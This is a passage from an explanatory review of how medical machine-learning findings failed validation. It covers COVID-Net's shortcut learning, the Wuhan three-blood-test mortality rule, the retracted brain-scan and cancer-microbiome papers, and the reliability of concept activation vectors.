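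The result therefore mainly supports the claim that networks trained this way tend to learn shortcuts. It applies to COVID-Net by inference, because COVID-Net's training data had the same flaw. The Allen School goes further and calls COVID-Net one of "the faulty models". It adds that several hospitals had apparently deployed COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or non-existent, since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

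Explanation tools had supported a false reassurance in one project and helped to expose the problem in the other, largely because the researchers used them differently. Janizek said that such a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems became clear only over many. DeGrave and colleagues looked at many images and checked what they saw by changing them. Some later work adopted only part of this approach. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites them to argue that external data alone can't establish that a model is robust, but then verifies its own model with gradient heat maps of example scans.

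### COVID-Net itself on other data

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, downloaded the COVID-Net weights released in March 2021 and compared them with four standard networks that they trained themselves. One of their datasets came from a single databank covering 11 medical centres in the Valencia region of Spain, where laboratory tests had confirmed which patients were infected and which were not. Another was a later version of COVID-Net's collection, which combined six sources. They also made two hybrids by taking the infected patients from one dataset and the uninfected patients from the other.

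| Training data | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia only | Valencia | 0.65–0.72 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Valencia only | Other datasets | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
| Combined sources | Same combination | 0.94–1.00 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Combined sources | Other datasets | 0.10–0.61 | 0.04–0.80 |

Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of infected patients that the network detects. Each range covers several networks. COVID-Net can appear only in the lower half of the table because Dhont and colleagues had only its trained weights and did not retrain it. They report that all five networks, including COVID-Net, did much worse outside the data they were trained on.

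The hybrids provide the clearest evidence of what the four standard networks had learned. In one hybrid, the infected patients came from Valencia and the uninfected ones from the combined collection, and in the other the sources were reversed. A network trained on one hybrid and tested on the other caught only 4% to 8% of infected patients, far fewer than it would have caught by guessing. The networks were wrong this consistently because they had learned to identify the source of the image.

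Dhont and colleagues also drew heat maps with XRAI, which marks whole regions. The highlighted areas were rarely inside the lungs for any of the five networks, the opposite of what COVID-Net's developers had reported. The two audits used different explanation methods and different versions of the network, so their results don't directly contradict each other. XRAI's results are also questionable because the method had failed the random-weight test on chest X-rays.

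Another experiment by Dhont and colleagues makes the dispute over the maps less important. They blacked out everything outside the lungs in every X-ray and retrained the four standard networks on what remained. On the combined collection, neither performance nor bias changed. Because the networks could no longer use text or corner tokens, Dhont and colleagues attribute the bias to overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise, that remained after they tried to standardise the images. The outline of the lungs was also still visible and may have contributed.

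This undermines the reasoning behind the COVID-Net audit even if GSInquire was perfectly faithful. The developers inferred that the network was using relevant information because GSInquire highlighted areas inside the lungs. But the lung area of an X-ray contains contrast and noise from the machine as well as any signs of disease, and a map that highlights the lungs doesn't show which of these the network used.

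Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, later tested how well the design could do with better data by retraining COVID-Net and nine other published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospitals. COVID-Net's AUC was 0.70 on new images from the same database, 0.72 on 11,204 X-rays from hospitals in Leeds, and 0.63 on 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain. The best of the ten designs scored 0.75, 0.78 and 0.71 on the same three sets.

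The design could learn something that carried over to an unfamiliar British hospital, but its performance fell far short of what the original test had suggested. Some of the gap reflects how hard the task is, since many infected people have no visible signs on an X-ray and other kinds of pneumonia look similar. When Harkness and colleagues removed patients with other pneumonias from the Leeds data, COVID-Net's AUC was 0.80. The Spanish result is harder to interpret because the Granada images were already cropped and the dataset used a different rule for deciding who counted as infected. Cropping the images to the lungs made little difference to the best design, whose AUC in Leeds went from 0.78 to 0.77.

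### Three blood tests and a prediction of death

In *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used blood samples from 485 patients in Wuhan to find the tests that best predicted death. They reported that three tests could predict individual patients' outcomes more than 10 days in advance with over 90% accuracy. Readers could see how the model worked without a heat map.

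The tests measure lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release; high-sensitivity C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation; and lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, as a percentage of all white cells. The whole model fits in four lines:

| LDH (units per litre) | CRP (mg per litre) | Lymphocytes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 or more | Not used | Not used | Death |
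| Below 365 | Below 41.2 | Not used | Survival |
| Below 365 | 41.2 or more | Above 14.7% | Survival |
| Below 365 | 41.2 or more | 14.7% or less | Death |

The team selected the three tests using data from 375 patients and fitted the rule to 351 of them who had complete results. Of those 351, 159 had died. The separate test group had 110 patients, of whom 13 died. Predicting survival for everyone in that group would have been 88% accurate, so an accuracy above 90% is less impressive than it sounds. The 10-day figure also depends on at most 13 deaths in the test group.

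The timing of the blood samples matters even more. The team fitted the rule to each patient's last sample, which was taken after recovery for survivors and near death for patients who died. Telling these two groups apart is much easier than predicting which newly admitted patients will die, when all of them are ill. The team also applied the finished rule to earlier samples from the test patients, counting backwards from the outcome to find how early it worked. A doctor at the bedside can't count backwards, because nobody knows how many days remain.

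The team released its data and code, and within days of publication other researchers had downloaded them to retrain the rule. They kept the same three tests, refitted the rule on 1,000 random selections of the training patients, and applied each version to the 110 test patients. On average, 70% of the patients predicted to die did die, with a range of 52% to 81%. The rules caught 86% of deaths on average, with a range of 62% to 100%. All the refitted rules were as readable as the original, and their results varied because the dataset was small.

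### The rule in other hospitals

Three groups published external tests of the rule in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2021, and Yan and colleagues replied in the same issue. Barish and colleagues tested it on patients in the New York area and concluded that it had "limited clinical utility". Quanjel and colleagues tried to replicate it in Dutch patients. Dupuis and colleagues applied it to patients in French intensive care units and found "limited applicability". *Machine learning-based derivation and external validation of a tool to predict death* (Xu, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a fall in the rule's accuracy from 90% to between 40% and 50% in one external cohort.

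A difference in death rates can't explain why accuracy fell by half, so the rule must have become worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. In the Wuhan data that Xu and colleagues used, 159 of 345 patients died, or 46%, compared with 17% of their own patients in Seattle. Suppose a rule catches 90% of deaths and correctly clears 90% of survivors. About 88% of its predicted deaths are real when the death rate is 46%, but only 65% are when it is 17%. That is a serious loss for a doctor acting on the prediction, but the rule's overall accuracy is 90% in both places.

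False alarms are the most likely reason for the rule's low accuracy. If 17 of every 100 patients at a hospital die and the rule is right for 45, it is wrong for 55. At most 17 of those errors can be missed deaths, so at least 38 must be survivors who were predicted to die. The timing of the original samples would produce this kind of error. A patient who arrives very ill and later recovers may have an LDH above 365 on the first day, and the first line of the rule then predicts death regardless of any other measurement. The same line would probably apply to a large share of intensive care patients, since nearly all of them are very ill. Laboratories also use different methods to measure LDH, which can give different results for the same blood sample.

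The team fitted the rule to samples taken shortly before the outcome, so a poor result on blood taken at admission doesn't show that the rule fails on those later samples. But a prediction made that late is of little use for deciding treatment. The external tests were still relevant, because the original paper had proposed using the rule to give more than 10 days' warning.

### Do the three tests matter?

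LDH, CRP and lymphocytes may still be related to death from COVID-19 even though the rule failed. A test can rank patients correctly in every hospital while the cut-off that separates death from survival differs between hospitals. The surgical ink study found a similar difference between ranking performance and performance at a fixed threshold.

Xu and colleagues trained a model on COVID-19 patients in Seattle, using information from their first 24 hours in hospital, and tested it on the Wuhan patients. It ranked those patients well by risk, with an AUC of 0.85, but at the usual 50% risk cut-off it identified only 22% of the patients who died. As a yes-or-no rule, the model would have looked like a failure in Wuhan, although most of what it had learned about risk carried over.

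Other researchers have arrived at much the same tests. *Clinical characteristics and a decision tree model to predict death outcome* describes another small decision tree, for patients with severe COVID-19, that uses LDH, CRP, and the ratio of neutrophils (another white blood cell) to lymphocytes. Its developers started with about 20 candidates, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. This supports the claim about the disease, that these measurements are associated with death, but not the particular thresholds from Wuhan.

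There is much less support for the idea that these three tests are special. The Seattle model used age, sex and nine other blood measurements, such as platelet count and total white cell count, but not LDH, CRP or lymphocyte percentage. It still reached 0.85 on the Wuhan patients. Many blood measurements change together as a patient gets worse, so several different short lists can predict death about equally well. Yan and colleagues called their three tests "crucial predictive biomarkers". The tests are predictive, but the Seattle result suggests that a model can predict death without them.

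The same study suggests that the Wuhan patients may have been unusually easy to classify. The Seattle model did better on them than on new patients from its own hospitals, where its AUC was 0.72. The confidence intervals just touch, so the difference could partly be chance. If the difference is real, some of the original rule's accuracy came from how easy the patients were to classify rather than from the choice of tests.

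### What readability bought

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that medicine and criminal justice should use models that people can read directly. An explanation produced by a separate method can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original model. It must be wrong for some cases, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also objected that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it, which is what went wrong in the COVID-Net audit.

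Rudin argued that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are already meaningful, such as age or a blood test result. When many models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is probably among them. For example, the Pittsburgh pneumonia rules did about as well as a neural network.

The Wuhan rule supports the argument about faithfulness because nobody has had to ask what it computes. When it failed, critics could directly examine the thresholds and the patients. With COVID-Net, researchers have disagreed about whether the model based its predictions on the lungs, and they needed image editing and retraining to make progress on the question.

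Being readable did not make the rule valid in other hospitals, and Rudin's argument doesn't imply that it would. A doctor who reads the number 365 in the rule can't tell that it came from samples taken at the end of each patient's stay, because only the description of the data includes that information. The argument about many equally good models also has a drawback, because when many simple rules fit a small dataset about equally well, the one a team publishes depends partly on which patients were in the training set, as the 1,000 refitted versions showed.

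The rule was quick to test and reuse. Svirbely (2020), in *COVID19 Model of Yan for Mortality*, had turned the preprint into a working decision table by 14 April 2020, before the journal version appeared. Gemmar (2020) posted an alternative analysis of the same data that June, and the three external tests followed within eight months of publication. Some of this speed came from open data and from the use of blood tests that most hospitals already had on record. An opaque model with public weights can be tested too, as Dhont and colleagues did with COVID-Net, but they had to assemble suitable X-rays and run the software, whereas a hospital could check the Wuhan rule with a spreadsheet.

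The rule's simplicity also creates a risk, because anyone can copy it into a decision table and use it on patients before it has been tested at other hospitals. But a simple rule is also easier to repair. A hospital could keep the three blood tests and set new thresholds using samples taken from its own patients at admission. This new rule would need its own external validation.

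## 2017 to 2024: two explained findings that were retracted

The Wuhan team called its three blood tests biomarkers because a model had selected them. Two other teams made bolder claims on the same basis. One claimed that certain words and brain regions distinguished young adults with suicidal thoughts from others, and the other claimed that certain microbes marked different types of cancer. The brain-scan team retracted its paper in 2023, and the editors of *Nature* retracted the cancer paper in 2024. The problems in both papers arose before the final model was trained, so even a perfect explanation of that model would not have made the findings valid.

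### Suicidal thoughts in brain scans

In 2017, Marcel Just, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues reported a way to recognise people with suicidal thoughts from their brain activity. Such a test could be useful because patients don't always tell clinicians about these thoughts. The team scanned 17 young adults with suicidal thoughts and 17 without, while each person thought about ten words related to suicide, ten positive words and ten negative words.

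The classifier used only six of the words: "death", "cruelty", "trouble", "carefree", "good" and "praise". For each word, it used the activity in five brain regions, which the researchers associated with thinking about oneself. They trained it on 33 people, used it to predict which group the remaining person belonged to, and repeated this for everyone. It was right for 31 of the 34, or 91%. The researchers concluded that people with suicidal thoughts represent ideas about life and death differently, and suggested that the differences could guide therapy.

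A stepwise search had selected the six words by starting with the word that best separated the groups and adding the next best until accuracy fell. A similar search selected the regions. Verstynen and Kording (2023), in *Overfitting to ‘predict’ suicidal ideation*, objected that both searches appeared to use data from all 34 participants, including whoever was later held out for testing.

Suppose a researcher has four patients, four controls and 1,000 measurements, each "high" or "low" at random with equal probability. The chance that a given measurement separates the groups perfectly, in either direction, is 2 in 256, so about eight of the 1,000 will do so by luck. The researcher picks one of these after looking at all eight people, then runs the leave-one-out test. Whoever is left out, the measurement separates the other seven perfectly and classifies the left-out person correctly. The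 classifier scores 100%, but it would be right only half the time on new people.

A sound test would repeat the search in every round, using only the seven people in the training set. About 16 measurements would separate those seven perfectly, but only about half would also classify the eighth person correctly, so accuracy would be near 50%.

The 2017 search had plenty of room for this kind of luck. Picking six words out of 30 one step at a time means trying at least 165 combinations, and the team had regions to choose as well. Verstynen and Kording reran the classifier with other choices of features:

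| Words and regions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The team's six words and five regions | 91% |
| The team's six words, all regions | 65% |
| All 30 words, the team's five regions | 59% |
| All words, all regions | 41% |
| Features from Verstynen and Kording's own stepwise search | 32% |

A classifier can score below 50% when it has no useful information. Leaving out one patient leaves 16 patients and 17 controls to train on, so such a classifier tends to label that patient a control.

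The table is weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems, because accuracy would also drop if the six words mattered and the other 24 only added noise. Verstynen and Kording's search selected just one word, "vitality", and two regions, only one of which the original team had used. Their search can't have followed the original procedure closely, because the original team had not shared that part of its code.

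While revising its reply to the criticism, Just's team confirmed that the method was flawed. The team wrote in its retraction notice of 6 April 2023 that it had overestimated the accuracy because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset" (Retraction Watch, *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*, 2023). Verstynen had first emailed the team about the problem three years earlier.

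Other critics had already found signs of tuning. Dukart and three co-authors varied six settings in the team's code, such as the minimum size of a brain cluster (*Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry*, 2021). Each setting was already at the value that gave the highest accuracy, and even small changes often lowered accuracy substantially. One of the six was a cluster that someone had copied by hand for a single control participant.

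The 2017 paper included an apparent replication. The team applied the finished classifier to 21 more people with suicidal thoughts, whose scans had been too poor for the main analysis, and reported an accuracy of 87%. The classifier identified 17 of the 21, but the 87% also counted the 17 controls from the main analysis. Dukart and co-authors pointed out that the team had left out the 24 controls excluded from that analysis. Without them, nobody can tell whether the classifier was detecting suicidal thoughts or poor scans.

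### A correct explanation of the brain-scan model

The classifier was simple enough to explain exactly. It was a naive Bayes model, which treats each measurement as separate evidence and adds the evidence up. With the variant the team used, the log odds that a person belonged to the suicidal group were

$$c + \sum_{j=1}^{30}\frac{\mu^S_j - \mu^C_j}{\sigma_j^2}\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity for one word in one region, $\mu^S_j$ and $\mu^C_j$ are its averages in the suicidal and control groups, $\sigma_j^2$ is its variance within the groups, and $c$ is a constant. Each term is one measurement's contribution to the score. A faithful feature attribution would have correctly shown that activity for "death" in a frontal region raised one person's score and that activity for "praise" lowered another's.

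But the formula starts with the 30 chosen measurements. It contains no record of the words and regions that the team tried and dropped, so no attribution method applied to it could reveal how the 30 were chosen. A retraining test would not have helped either, because this kind of model has no random seed and would come out the same each time.

The features also looked plausible, but this was almost guaranteed because every word on the list was about suicide or carried a strong emotional meaning. Nearly any six words from it, including a set with Verstynen and Kording's "vitality", would have supported an explanation of how suicidal people think.

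The larger study that the team had promised, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026. It compared 89 young adults who had suicidal thoughts with 65 who did not. Dolan (2026) reports in *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts in the brains* that accuracy was only about 57 to 61%. If this is the share of all participants classified correctly, it is hardly better than putting everyone in the suicidal group, which would be right for 58%. The researchers had also excluded 77 other people whose attention wandered in the scanner.

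The larger study gives some support to one of the six original words. Suicide-related words separated the groups slightly, even when the analysis used only "death" and "funeral". Positive and negative words did no better than chance, and five of the six words from 2017 were positive or negative.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues looked for microbial DNA in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of sequencing data covering 33 types of cancer. They reported distinctive microbial signatures in the tissue and blood of patients with most major types, and proposed a blood test based on them. The finding helped launch a company, Micronoma, and other papers had cited the study 610 times by the time it was retracted.

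In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) rechecked the data because some of the microbes the models relied on were known only from plants, the ocean or extreme environments.

Sequencing a tumour produces millions of short stretches of DNA called reads, nearly all of them human. Poore's team compared the reads that had failed to match the human genome with almost 60,000 microbial genomes. But matching reads to the human genome misses many human ones, leaving an average of between 1.4 and 3.3 million per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues rechecked. Many published bacterial genomes are unfinished drafts, and some contain pieces of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. The team's database did not include the human genome, so a leftover human read that matched one of these pieces was counted as bacterial.

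The effect on the counts was enormous. These are the average reads per sample for the three most abundant genera (groups of related species) in bladder cancer:

| Genus | Original count | Count in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

Gihawi and colleagues also reproduced the error. They took the unmatched reads from one bladder tumour and compared them with all the *Streptococcus* genomes available in 2016, including drafts. They got 1.4 million matches, of which 98% were human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database cut the matches to 10,792.

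### How zeros became a strong predictor

Inflated counts don't explain why the models were so accurate, so Gihawi and colleagues looked at normalisation, which adjusts the counts for differences between the laboratories that sequenced the samples. Poore's team trained its models on the adjusted values.

The clearest example is *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. It was the most important feature in one of the models for identifying adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland. All 79 of these tumours had a raw count of zero for the virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655, and hardly any other samples had a value that low.

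| | Adrenocortical tumours (79) | All other samples (17,546) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count above zero | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised value of 3.078874655 or less | 71 | 77 |

Only one sample in the collection contained any trace of the virus, so the raw count is useless for predicting adrenocortical cancer, but the normalised value predicts it very well. A model that flags every sample with a normalised value at or below 3.078874655 catches 90% of the adrenocortical tumours and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other samples. About half of the flagged samples have the cancer, although only 0.4% of all samples do.

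To see how widespread the problem was, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the original team's normalised values and ran that team's code. The resulting models, one for each of 32 cancer types, had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%. Fourteen did at least as well as the published models.

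Gihawi and colleagues concluded that normalisation had attached the cancer type to the data. This is label leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the answer that a real new patient's data would not. Holding out samples for testing does not prevent this if the same step has already added that information to all of them. Gihawi and colleagues could not find exactly where the code went wrong. In a reader comment under Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), Aaron Thomason wrote that *Hepandensovirus* was one of 58 nearly empty entries that the code had marked for removal but left in. That could explain how the virus reached the model, but not why its values varied with the cancer type.

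### The authors' defence

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the original paper, rejected both criticisms in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). They said that the normalisation software never received the cancer types. They also trained new models on data from one sequencing centre at a time, so that differences between laboratories couldn't help the models, and found that raw and normalised counts predicted the cancer type about equally well.

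Using raw counts is a reasonable reply to the charge of leakage, because normalisation hasn't added anything to them. It doesn't show that the signal was microbial, because human DNA had inflated the raw counts.

They searched the original database for human DNA and found it in only about 1% of the genomes. Removing every affected genus made little difference to accuracy. But the share of contaminated genomes is a poor guide to the number of false matches, because a great many human reads can match a single contaminated draft genome. The search also missed some contamination. When the same researchers later built a more sensitive tool and compared it with the earlier one on two other databases, it found at least twice as many contaminated genomes.

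The team attributed the lower counts in the reanalysis mainly to a newer and more complete human genome, which did not exist in 2020. That is a fair defence of their conduct but not of their counts, because any reads the newer genome removed from the bacterial total were probably human.

In *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, Austin and Korem (2025) objected that a column of zeros can legitimately become informative after a transformation, even one that processes each sample separately and so can't leak the label. Their example was the centred log ratio, which divides each count by the geometric mean of its sample and takes the logarithm. Korem was also a co-author of the 2024 defence.

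Suppose two patients have counts of (100, 100, 0) and (10, 10, 0) for two bacteria and a virus. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so software replaces the zeros with a small number, say 1. The geometric means are 21.5 and 4.6, and the virus gets values of −3.07 and −1.54. Neither patient has the virus, but its value differs between them because it reflects the amount of other microbes in each patient. If that amount differs between cancers, the virus column will predict the cancer type.

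The argument shows that the experiment with zeros does not by itself prove label leakage, but it is less clear that the argument explains the shrimp virus. In the example, two patients get the same value only if their other counts have the same geometric mean, and 71 tumours are unlikely to match to nine decimal places that way. This isn't conclusive, because the original study used a different and more complicated normalisation method.

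### A correct explanation of the shrimp virus

The original model did rely on the normalised *Hepandensovirus* values to identify adrenocortical carcinoma. A faithful attribution method would have ranked the virus first for that cancer, as the model's ranking did. An intervention test would also have shown this reliance, because raising the virus's value in one of the 71 tumours would probably have lowered the model's score for the cancer.

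The mistake was reading the column's name as a fact about the patient. Even if Austin and Korem are right that nothing leaked, the column would carry information about other microbes, and the tumours would still contain no shrimp virus. Discovering this required checking the raw counts, which were not part of the model's input.

The explanation was still useful, though not in the way the team intended. Gihawi and colleagues write that the implausible microbes were not a fatal flaw in themselves but led them to examine the models more closely. In the brain-scan study, all the features sounded reasonable, so there was no similar warning sign.

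### Retraction and later reanalyses

*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, expert reviewers examined the criticism and the reply, and confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the research, told the Wall Street Journal that the retraction was warranted but that the paper's major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* (Becker's Hospital Review).

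At least a dozen other studies had reused the data. One was a 2022 paper that predicted cancer survival and drug response from the same microbial values. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew it in *Retraction Note* after they repeated their analysis with updated methods and could not reproduce the results.

Later checks have confirmed that the original counts were wrong. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* (2026) compared them with results from a separate study of mouth tumours, which had identified bacteria by sequencing a gene that human cells lack. The original counts had a correlation of −0.03 with those results, while counts made from the Cancer Genome Atlas data by another method reached 0.73. The 2020 method therefore failed to measure some bacteria that can be measured in these tumours.

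Researchers still dispute whether most cancers have their own microbes. Gihawi's co-author Steven Salzberg and colleagues recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and reported in September 2025 that they found no association between microbes and many of the types, according to ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome*. In *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) compared those counts with the revised ones from Sepich-Poore and colleagues. For about 20 of 24 cancers, the two microbial profiles of the same cancer were more similar to each other than to the profiles of other cancers.

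Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the profiles are biological and not artefacts of processing. But the two sets of counts come largely from the same sequenced samples, so bacteria that contaminated a sample in the operating theatre or laboratory would appear in both. If hospitals handled different cancers differently, the contamination would look like a signature of the cancer.

Tests against known infections are more informative, and their results were mixed. Both sets of counts detected human papillomavirus well in head and neck cancers, where doctors had tested for it separately. Both were poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B in liver cancer. In stomach tumours with Epstein-Barr virus, Salzberg's counts detected the virus, but the revised counts from Poore's group missed it in every sample.

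## 2018 to 2026: explanations in terms of human concepts

Concept explanations describe a model in terms that doctors use, such as "bone spur", by attaching those names to directions or numbers inside a network. The name may not match what the direction or number contains. Similarly, the adrenal cancer model relied on a column named after a shrimp virus, but the column's values had almost nothing to do with the virus.

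Researchers have found this fault in the two main methods, concept activation vectors and concept bottleneck models. Most of the evidence comes from photographs, computer-drawn shapes and handwritten digits. Only one of the critical studies below, a study of knee X-rays, reused the data behind a published medical finding.

### Finding a concept in a trained network

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018, introduced concept activation vectors. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a retinal model uses microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the eye. The researcher runs images of microaneurysms and a set of random images through the model, and records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers per image. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the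 two sets. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the microaneurysm images.

The next step measures how the score for a diagnosis changes when the activity moves slightly in that direction. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$ and $h$ computes the diagnosis score from it, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

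The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of images with the diagnosis for which $S(x)$ is positive. Suppose the layer outputs only two numbers, the concept activation vector is (1, 0), and four patients have mild disease.

| Patient | Slope of the diagnosis score | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Sensitivity along (0.995, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50, −0.20) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
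| B | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | (0.02, 0.30) | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| D | (−0.30, 0.40) | −0.30 | −0.34 |

Three of the four sensitivities along (1, 0) are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The last column shows what happens if another set of random images tilts the vector by about six degrees. Patient C's sensitivity changes sign and the score drops to 0.5, which would mean that the concept has no consistent effect. Because the score only counts signs, patient C matters as much as patient A. A high score means that the concept shifts the model's output in the same direction for most patients, but the shift may be tiny.

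To guard against chance results, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This removes meaningless directions, but it can't show that a consistent direction represents the concept it is named after.

Kim et al. also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions, and tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people who judged the same thing from heat maps were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

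### The retinopathy finding

Kim and colleagues then applied the method to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). For level 4, the signs doctors look for had high TCAV scores, and a sign that is not diagnostic of that level had a low one. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists bleeding, new blood vessels and scars from laser treatment among the concepts tested. The scars call for some caution because a model that relies on them is partly recognising patients who have already been treated.

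For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as expected, but so did HMA, a related concept more typical of level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, so reliance on HMA could explain this error.

One doctor reviewed these results and said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1. Her review shows that most of the scores agreed with medical knowledge and that the exception looked like a mistake, but it doesn't show that the model relied on HMA. The paper reports no intervention test of this, such as reducing the activity along the HMA direction and checking whether the model graded fewer level 1 eyes as level 2.

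At least one later paper misreported this odd result. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, says that the aneurysm concept scored high for level 2, where a doctor would expect it, instead of level 1.

Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, ran a similar analysis on a different network, trained on four public collections of retinal images. For each of six signs, they used 45 images that showed it and 20 different sets of images that did not. Microaneurysms scored highest for level 1 and new blood vessels for level 4, which agrees with the earlier study. For level 2, a type of abnormal small vessel that doctors mainly associate with level 3 scored highest. Some of the level 2 images contained it, and the model graded several level 3 images as level 2. In both studies, the unexpected score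 belonged to a sign of the next level up, and the model confused those two levels.

The broad finding that concept scores for retinopathy models mostly match the diagnostic criteria has therefore replicated with new data and a new network. However, Storås and Sundgaard judged the scores against grading guidelines and did not test whether changing the signs in an image changed the grade. They also rebuilt the vectors from images cropped around each sign and got similar scores. This is mild evidence that the vectors don't depend on the rest of the retina, although the crops removed very little from low-resolution images.

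### How much the vector depends on the researcher's choices

A linear classifier can use anything that distinguishes the concept images from the others, so the vector depends on which images the researcher collects. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in a network that recognises everyday scenes, using two public collections of photographs to compute vectors for 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "box". The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The vectors still detected their concepts well within their own collections, with an average AUC above 0.85, so good detection doesn't show that a researcher has found *the* direction for a concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend collecting examples that resemble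 the network's training data.

Concepts that occur together can also make TCAV scores misleading. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) drew images of coloured shapes in which only triangles were red, and trained a network to recognise several classes, including striped triangles. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and colour was not part of that class's definition, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. Red still had a high TCAV score, because its vector pointed partly in the direction of "triangle". The same thing could have happened with HMA in the retinopathy study, since an eye with one sign of the disease often has others.

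Results can also depend on the choice of layer. In one of the networks trained on shapes, the concept "cross" raised the score for a class in one layer and lowered it in another, although a linear classifier could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistent the direction of the effect was across layers, on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (the same direction in every layer). Most results were fairly consistent, with an average of 0.84 for the shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, but 23% of those for shapes and 14% of those for photographs scored 0.5 or less.

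More computing can reduce the variation caused by the choice of random images, but not the uncertainty about which concept images or layer to use. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions a concept activation vector's variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. The TCAV score may keep varying however large $N$ is, because images whose underlying sensitivity is zero can be measured as positive in one run and negative in another. Averaging the score over several runs reduces this variation.

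Researchers have begun to run similar checks on concepts that nobody chose in advance. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares the concepts that a sparse autoencoder learns from hospital records under different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features.

### Convincing scores for melanoma

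Nicolson and colleagues also re-examined the use of these vectors in skin cancer diagnosis. Yan and colleagues had used them this way in 2023, on images that were not public. Nicolson's group trained a melanoma network on similar images, reaching an AUC of 0.91, and built vectors for 12 clinical concepts, such as irregular streaks and irregular blood vessels.

With random images for comparison, the linear classifiers recognised the clinical concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison images were ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. The TCAV scores looked convincing because many were consistent across layers, and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

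However, with the second set of comparison images, vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other. Both came from comparisons with the same images, which showed no vessels, so each may represent little more than the presence of vessels. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

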